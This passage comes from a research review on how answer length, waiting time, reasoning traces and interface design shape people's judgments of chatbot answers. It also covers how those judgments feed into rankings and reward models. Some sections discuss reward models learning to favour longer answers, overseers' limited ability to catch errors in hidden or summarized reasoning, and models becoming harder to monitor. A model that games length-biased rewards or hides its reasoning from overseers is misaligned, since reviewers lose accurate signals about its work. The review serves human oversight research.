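The two studies differ on behaviour, since Tan and colleagues found that waiting had no effect on how many prompts people sent. But their longest wait was 20 seconds, and compar:IA visitors hardly reacted to waits of that length either. Tan and colleagues' participants also had assigned tasks to finish, so they were less free to leave.

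The results agree best with those of Buell and Norton, whose travel-site users valued seeing the search but didn't value a longer search more. Even so, the effect on compar:IA is surprisingly large. In a laboratory study by Zhou and colleagues, summarized by Chen and colleagues, the speed at which text appeared had only a small effect on ratings of its quality, and readers preferred a pace slightly faster than reading speed. The effect was probably larger on compar:IA because no reader can follow text that arrives in 0.3 seconds, and because users could see the contrast with a second answer.

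### Longer answers win more votes

Extra text affected the votes much more than extra waiting time did. In the same compar:IA data, an answer one log unit longer than its rival (about 2.7 times as long) won 13.9 points more often. Doubling the length was therefore associated with a gain of nearly 10 points, compared with at most 1.4 points for doubling the wait.

This is only a correlation, unlike the random draw. Longer answers may win because they cover more of what the visitor asked, and they also tend to look different. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tried to separate length from appearance in 127,092 compar:IA votes. They adjusted for which model wrote the answer and for bold text, lists, headings, variety of vocabulary and other features. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival then had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would raise an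 even chance to 52%. The associations with winning were somewhat larger for bold text (11.0%) and varied vocabulary (16.8%).

Much of the advantage of long answers may therefore come from the formatting that tends to accompany them. Length also had a larger effect among short answers. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among answers below the median length, but by only 6.3% among longer ones. This may be because people want a reasonably complete answer, since a simple preference for more words should persist among longer answers. Or readers may stop noticing length once both answers fill the screen.

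In the laboratory, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. The compar:IA votes are consistent with the effect on confidence, but they can't show whether length helped voters spot errors, because compar:IA has no record of which answers were correct. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting instead.

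### Long answers and long reasoning

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI systems each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people compared the chatbots' answers in blind votes. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. These figures are for the length of the answer, which can differ from the length of the reasoning trace.

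One of the ten chatbots had been trained on long reasoning traces. It had by far the best score on a school mathematics contest, 66.7%, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA's own trained version of the same starting model, which NVIDIA had also made. But it placed eighth of ten with voters. The voting site hid the reasoning, so people saw only the answers, which were often short. In 8.6% of cases the reasoning used up the token limit, and the site had to request a final answer separately.

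This is only one model, and other weaknesses could explain its poor rating. Still, the example shows that a general preference for length doesn't guarantee higher ratings for a model that reasons longer. When an interface hides the trace, extra reasoning can influence voters only by changing the answer or how long they wait for it.

### From votes to training

Developers use votes to rank chatbots and also to train them. Training often involves a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to vote for longer answers, the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the chatbot can raise its score by writing more.

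Researchers have known for years about the length effect in preference data. Singhal and colleagues investigated it in *A Long Way to Go*, first released in 2023, which Chen and colleagues cite for this effect. More recent work tries to remove the effect during training. Termignon and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bu and colleagues on reducing length bias in reward models.

The second stage of *RSI Arena* shows that training with raw votes can lead to longer answers. Huang and colleagues gave each AI system the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it, without mentioning that longer answers had tended to win. Five of the ten chatbots then gave longer answers. The chatbot with the largest increase went from a median of 61 tokens to 508, and its rating rose more than any other's.

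That increase may not have been padding. A 61-token answer is only a few sentences, and the chatbot's rating rose sharply even after the researchers adjusted for length. Not every system responded to the votes by writing more. The strongest chatbot cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and kept its place, and another gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

### Correcting rankings for length

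Most public rankings now adjust for length statistically instead of asking voters to ignore it. The usual method estimates how strongly each model tends to win and how strongly style affects votes, both at once:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers in a feature such as length, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight that voters give to that feature. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50%.

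Suppose people like two models equally when their answers are the same length, but model A usually writes more, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds that it wins a vote. Model A will then win about 62% of votes. A ranking without the length term would attribute that whole advantage to A's strength, while a ranking with the term would show the two models tied.

LMSYS (2024), the group behind the ranking now called Arena, introduced this method as "style control". It adjusts for answer length and the number of headings, bold passages and list items. Arena reported that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025.

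compar:IA also adjusts for length and formatting by default, with large effects on some models. On 27 July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th, as Zilinskas and colleagues recorded. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a ranking from September 2025, adds loading time to the list of things it adjusts for. Chen and colleagues suggest going further and recording whether an answer was stored, how fast it appeared and how the site displayed any reasoning.

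It isn't clear that the adjusted rankings are better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared several versions of the compar:IA ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. The correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. These differences could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that adjustment brings the ranking closer to ability.

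Longer answers may sometimes be better, in which case adjusting a ranking for length removes a real advantage along with the bias. The votes alone aren't enough to tell how much of each was removed, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. The adjustment also doesn't change the votes themselves, so a developer who trains a model on them without a separate correction still passes on the preference for length.

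### How often users question an answer

Votes record which of two answers people prefer, but most chatbot users see only one answer and have to decide whether to accept it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what they say next. They took English-language conversations from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. An AI model then sorted users' replies to checkable claims or recommendations into three types:

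- **Accepting** a claim means carrying on without visibly questioning it.
- **Checking** means asking for support or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- **Challenging** means saying that the answer is wrong or offering a different one.

Of 368,644 such replies, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer, but this scrutiny was very uneven. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers they replied to. Many more of these conversations were about technical help than about writing.

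The figure also covers only people who replied, so it leaves out users who silently accepted a final answer or left to check it elsewhere. One person reviewed samples of the AI model's labels and agreed with about nine in ten of those marked as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

Several features of an answer were associated with more questioning by users, after adjustment for the topic, the chatbot, the length of the answer and other differences. Refusals had one of the strongest associations. When the chatbot declined part of a request, the ratio of challenging to accepting replies was about twice as high. Disclaimers were also associated with more checking and challenging, while expressions of uncertainty made only a small difference. Together, these features predicted the user's response barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.551.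 The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better, with an AUC of 0.592.

Biswas and Lin also noted whether the record of an answer included a reasoning trace. The table compares answers with a trace to those without one. A value above 1 means the reply was more common, relative to accepting, when the answer had a trace.

| Collection | Checking | Challenging |
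|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| WildChat | 0.99 | 0.86 |

In ShareChat, users asked more questions checking answers, and more challenging them, when the answers came with reasoning traces. In WildChat, users checked answers with traces about as often as those without, and challenged them less often. The two collections cover different products and users, and people may choose reasoning models for questions on which they already expect mistakes. The researchers recorded whether a trace was present, not how long it was or whether anyone had read it. These data therefore don't support a general claim that visible reasoning makes users more trusting or more suspicious.

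Slow answers could also reduce scrutiny by discouraging users from replying. In the WildChat conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, about one in six replies to an answer checked or challenged it. If long waits discourage these replies as much as other follow-ups, some users will leave with an answer they would otherwise have questioned. Neither study tested this, but researchers could use the same records to see whether such replies become rarer when servers are busy.

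## Whether interfaces should hide, normalize or explain reasoning length

A company that builds a chatbot can hide the length of the model's reasoning from users, normalize it by comparing each trace with similar ones, or explain what the length implies about the answer. There is little evidence for any of these options, and casual users and professional reviewers probably need different ones.

### What the main providers show

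Developers who build products on other companies' models can display only the reasoning those companies release. OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold the raw trace. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, include the summary only if the developer requests it. Anthropic returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, and some models may refuse to repeat it in the answer if asked. Anthropic says it summarizes to prevent misuse, so the policy isn't meant to stop users from misjudging answers.

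OpenAI doesn't return the raw reasoning either, but it reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response. Developers can also request a summary of the reasoning, according to a June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*. In the guide's example, a developer asks for the capital of France. The answer is six words long and the summary is more than 70, so a summary's length is a poor indicator of how hard a question was.

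DeepSeek releases the reasoning trace. Its guide, *Thinking Mode*, describes one field for the model's chain of thought and another for the answer. According to the Chinese version, *思考模式*, reasoning is on by default, at high effort. Palod and colleagues report that Google shows users a summary instead of the raw trace.

Effort settings are also hard to compare across providers. OpenAI offers "medium" and "high" as separate levels on many models, while DeepSeek treats a request for "medium" as "high". A product can also display a thinking time without receiving any reasoning text, because its software can time the wait.

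### Hiding the trace and the time

Hiding how long a model reasoned prevents overseers from mistaking length for care. The best evidence for hiding comes from the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which people who saw no reasoning seemed to make better use of a rating the AI didn't have. Shortening the reasoning did not have this benefit.

In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, however, people who saw only DeepSeek-R1's answers accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw full traces, and fewer right ones. The researchers suggest that these participants knew too little about the subjects to judge an answer on its own. Hiding the reasoning may therefore help someone who knows something the AI doesn't, but hurt someone who has no other way to judge the answer.

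Reasoning length is also hard to hide completely, because users still notice the wait. To remove that cue, a product would have to delay every answer until the slowest one could have finished. If most answers took 10 seconds and a few took two minutes, everyone would wait two minutes. On compar:IA, visitors whose answers took that long were less likely to ask a second question. A more realistic design would hide the trace, the timer and the token count, though people would still notice long waits.

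Hiding the trace prevents overseers from finding errors that show up only in the reasoning. For example, a trace may contradict its own answer, or mention several checks without showing any. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but they may omit repetition, such as a number that the model worked out three times, and that kind of repetition is more common in wrong traces. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a short trace does not necessarily mean that the model did little computation.

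### Normalizing length

A product can instead show length on a scale that takes the model and the task into account. One such scale is the *percentile*, the share of comparable traces that are shorter than the new one. The comparison group consists of *n* earlier traces from the same model, at the same reasoning budget, on the same type of task:

$$P(L) = \frac{100}{n}\Big(\#\{i : L_i < L\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{i : L_i = L\}\Big)$$

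Here $L$ is the length of the new trace, the $L_i$ are the lengths of the earlier traces, and # means "the number of". An earlier trace of the same length counts as half.

Suppose a chatbot displays "thought for 90 seconds" after a school mathematics question. The time depends on how busy the servers are, so the product uses the token count instead, which is 4,500. It compares this count with those of 200 earlier traces on school mathematics from the same model at the same setting. The new trace is longer than 184 of them, which puts it at the 92nd percentile. The product can then replace the label with "longer than nine in ten of this model's traces on such questions".

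The same trace length would be unremarkable on a different task, as these invented figures show.

| Task type | Median trace | 90th percentile | Percentile of a 4,500-token trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1,500 tokens | 4,100 tokens | 92 |
| Contract review | 6,000 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 35 |

Percentiles also make it easier to switch between models, since the same token count can be short for one model and long for another. A developer could calculate them from the token counts that OpenAI reports, without the text of the trace.

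The precision of the percentile depends on the size of the comparison group. The standard error of a percentile of 92 is about 2 points with 200 earlier traces but about 6 points with 20, which is too large to support a claim like "nine in ten".

A more basic weakness of a percentile is that it doesn't indicate whether a long trace is a good or bad sign. Someone who takes length as a sign of care may find "longer than nine in ten" more impressive than "90 seconds". The experiments on length and waiting used text, seconds or descriptions of a delay, so they don't establish how people would interpret a percentile.

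A percentile near 50 can also be falsely reassuring. If a type of task is hard for the model, a trace of typical length gets that percentile even though the answer may well be wrong. Length predicts errors in large part because it reflects difficulty, and comparing traces within one task type removes the differences in difficulty between types. Narrow task types make the comparison fairer but can make the percentile less informative about whether the answer is right.

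### When the comparison group is wrong

A chatbot often can't identify the type of task it has received. Suppose it can't distinguish school mathematics from contract review, so it pools equal numbers of traces from both. The 4,500-token mathematics trace is now longer than only about 64% of the pool, and an answer worth checking no longer stands out.

Ranking traces by length within the pooled group also misdirects reviewers. If 1% of the mathematics traces and 19% of the contract traces exceed 11,000 tokens, those traces make up the longest tenth of the pool. A reviewer who checks that tenth will read 19 contract reviews for every mathematics answer, even if the contract reviews are more reliable.

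A model update can make the old percentiles misleading. If a new version uses 40% fewer tokens on every question, the 4,500-token trace shrinks to 2,700. That might be the 77th percentile of the old group, so the warning disappears although the question is just as hard. If the new version instead uses 40% more tokens, roughly twice as many mathematics answers as before will exceed the old 90th percentile. Training can even remove most of the variation in length, as it did for the small map-reading model that Shin and colleagues trained, and a percentile would then rank answers by trivial differences.

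Changes of setting also matter when grouping traces. DeepSeek traces labelled "medium" and "high" belong in the same group. OpenAI's "pro" mode does more work on each request and bills for all of it, so its token counts need a separate group from those of the standard mode.

Some answers have no reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides on each request whether to reason first, and it may answer a simple factual question directly. Suppose 60 of 200 earlier answers had no trace, and a new trace is longer than 70 of the other 140. The new trace is at the 50th percentile among answers with a trace but at the 65th among all answers, so a label that gives a percentile has to make clear which group it uses.

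A product that offers one model at five effort levels and sorts questions into ten types needs 50 comparison groups, or 10,000 traces at 200 per group. Its developers have to collect these again for every new version of the model. Until they have enough traces from the current version, they would do better to show no percentile than one based on the old version.

### Explaining length with accuracy or confidence

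The most direct way to explain a long trace is to show how often such traces have ended in right answers. A label could read: "On questions like this, the model was right 58% of the time after traces this long, and 91% of the time after shorter ones." Unlike a percentile, this shows whether length is a good or bad sign. The difference in accuracy can be large enough to matter, as it was for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500.

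Someone has to check answers to produce these figures. If 29 of 50 checked answers with long traces were right, the observed accuracy is 58%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 44% and 71%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way takes about 370 checked answers in each length band, so two or three broad bands are more practical than ten narrow ones.

The figures also apply only to the kind of question that someone checked, because a link between length and accuracy found on one task often doesn't hold on another. For open-ended work with no single right answer, a company could instead record how often reviewers had to correct the output.

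Interfaces could also hide length and use it to calculate a confidence estimate. Devic and colleagues found that combining length with a model's stated confidence usually predicted errors better than using either alone. In a simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, people were also better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

Even a well-calibrated estimate may not improve decisions. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

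Arguments for and against an answer, unlike a confidence score, give the reader something specific to check. Readers who saw such arguments had the lowest false trust in the exam experiment, though the sample was too small to show that the arguments work better than full traces. They also take longer to read than a number, and a model has to write both sides.

### Explaining what a long trace contains

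A product can also explain length by showing what the model used it for. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that does this for DeepSeek-R1. A second AI model divides each trace into the phases that Marjanović and colleagues described, such as finding a first solution and then checking and refining it, and writes a short summary of each phase. The reader sees the phases as coloured blocks or as a timeline, and can click through to the original text.

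One of their examples shows how useful this could be. R1 was asked how many years passed between the end of a truce in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422, and 88.3% of the steps in its trace were checking and refinement. An overseer who saw only the length might have thought the question was hard, when nearly all of the trace came after the model had a first solution.

Felder and colleagues tested the interface with 18 people, each of whom used plain text, blocks and a timeline to study three different traces.

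| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of strategy summary (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating share spent on checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The first three rows give medians. People understood the traces better with the interface and found the work less demanding, though only the blocks reduced the workload significantly. The improvement in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because the interface displayed the share spent on checking. People didn't finish significantly faster with either view.

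The last row matters most for an overseer, and it shows no benefit. The problems were easy enough to solve without help. In one, a girl sells 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, and people had to find the total. An experiment on harder problems, with half of the answers wrong, would be a much better test of whether the interface helps people find errors.

Some participants became more doubtful when they saw the model check itself repeatedly, while most others said understanding the process made them more confident. Both reactions could be mistaken. The second model labels a passage as checking partly based on phrases like "let me check that again", so a label like "88% checking" could make empty repetition look like careful checking.

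### Less trust but no less reliance

Explanations can change what people say about an AI without changing what they do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested this with 26 NASA researchers, who asked an AI model questions about four papers on Mars missions and edited AI-written drafts. The PaperTrail interface broke the AI's answers into separate claims and matched each one with evidence from the papers. It also marked unsupported claims and showed relevant claims that the answer had left out. For comparison, participants also used an ordinary interface with links to source passages.

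The study measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{words in the longer version}}$$

The formula excludes common words such as "the". If a draft has 150 other words and someone replaces 30 of them, reliance is 1 − 30/150 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the person changed nothing.

| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail |
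|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability ratings fell significantly. The small differences in reliance and confidence could easily be due to chance. Seeing which claims lacked support made these researchers more wary of the AI, but they kept about as much of its text.

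Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest several reasons. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, and learning the interface may have left them less time to edit. The interface itself may also have seemed trustworthy, which could have offset their doubts about the AI. Or it may have reassured some people and alarmed others, so the effects cancelled out.

The result doesn't show that anyone relied on the AI too much. Someone who checks every claim, finds them all correct and changes nothing gets the same reliance score of 1 as someone who doesn't read the draft. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a modest effect. But it excluded 12 people who had completed the tasks, some of whom had finished quickly without using the interface's features, and even among the more engaged participants who remained, lower trust didn't lead to more editing.

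PaperTrail explains claims rather than reasoning length, but its lesson applies to any warning about long traces. A lower trust rating doesn't show that people catch more errors, so a company that tests such a warning needs to measure whether they do.

### Delaying answers on purpose

In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, slower replies seemed slightly more thoughtful to people, so they suggest that writing assistants and research tools could deliberately delay their answers. A product could infer what the user is trying to do and adjust the delay to match. It could also use the delay to ask a question, such as what the user expects the answer to include.

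The case for delaying answers rests on *positive friction*, the idea that a small obstacle can interrupt an automatic reaction and make people think. In an experiment by Park, Barber and colleagues, slower advice helped people tell good advice from bad. But the evidence for matching the delay to the task is weak, because Tan and colleagues found no sign that waiting affected creative tasks and advice tasks differently. Their main support for matching comes from participants' written comments, in which people doing advice tasks seemed less willing to accept a 20-second wait than people doing creative tasks.

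The objection is that such a delay deceives people. Some people in the experiment took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking, when the software was often holding back finished text. Tan and colleagues discuss this problem themselves, citing Shi's classification of deceptive designs, which includes *performative deliberation*, the use of pauses or slow pacing to imitate mental effort. They also warn that novices may trust slow answers more than experts do, and that even short artificial delays could be dangerous in healthcare or other urgent settings.

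Defenders could reply that some deception benefits the person deceived. Tan and colleagues describe a framework for such cases that covers why and how a designer deceives people, whether those people can find out, and whether an honest alternative exists. Users usually can't find out, because they have no way to verify how long the model really took.

A product can give people time to think without suggesting that the model is working harder by showing the answer at once but keeping the "accept" button locked for a few seconds. Chen and colleagues used a similar five-second countdown in their hiring experiment to keep people from rushing each decision, but they didn't test its effect. A product can also ask for the user's own estimate before showing the AI's.

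If a product tells users that it holds each answer for nine seconds so they can form their own view, they should keep any benefit of having time to reflect but lose any benefit that came from the system seeming to work harder. Tan and colleagues recommend either explaining deliberate delays or letting users control them, which would rule out designs that work only when users don't know the delay is deliberate.

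Artificial delay also removes information, because an experienced overseer can no longer treat a slow answer as even weak evidence of long reasoning.

### Casual users and professional reviewers

Hiding traces and timers by default seems reasonable for casual users. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a holiday plan is unlikely to read a trace, and a percentile would mean little to them. A plain progress indicator is still worth having, since some people mistake a long silence for a technical fault.

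Casual users also need something they can check. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. A link to a source is therefore probably more useful to casual users than an account of how long the model reasoned.

A professional who reviews hundreds of outputs has more reason to want the full trace. The four experts who tried early versions of the interface by Felder and colleagues all looked for an overview first, then opened the parts they wanted to inspect. A summary linked to the original steps would suit this, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those steps. A reviewer who needs them has to use a model like DeepSeek's, which makes them available. Access to the steps justifies only a small loss of accuracy, because people in the exam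 experiment accepted more than half of the wrong answers even when they could see the full trace.

Expertise may not protect reviewers from being swayed by an AI's reasoning. Chen and colleagues point out that experts could trust their own knowledge more, or be more impressed by reasoning that uses the technical language of their field. Writing down a judgment before seeing the reasoning isn't a complete safeguard either. Everyone in the hiring experiment did that, and those who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more often.

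Professionals also need a rule for what to check first, and they can build one from their own records:

1. Check a random sample of answers from the current model, at one effort setting and on one type of task.
2. Compare the accuracy of answers with long and short traces.
3. Check new answers from the less accurate group first.
4. Keep checking a few of the other answers at random, and start again when the model or the setting changes.

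The fourth step slightly reduces the number of errors caught. In the earlier worked example with 100 answers, a reviewer who could check 50 caught an average of 20.6 errors by checking all those with long traces. If the reviewer instead checks 40 of those and picks the other 10 at random from the remaining answers, the average falls by about two, to 18.4. But the random checks give the reviewer a chance of noticing when answers with long traces are no longer more likely to be wrong.
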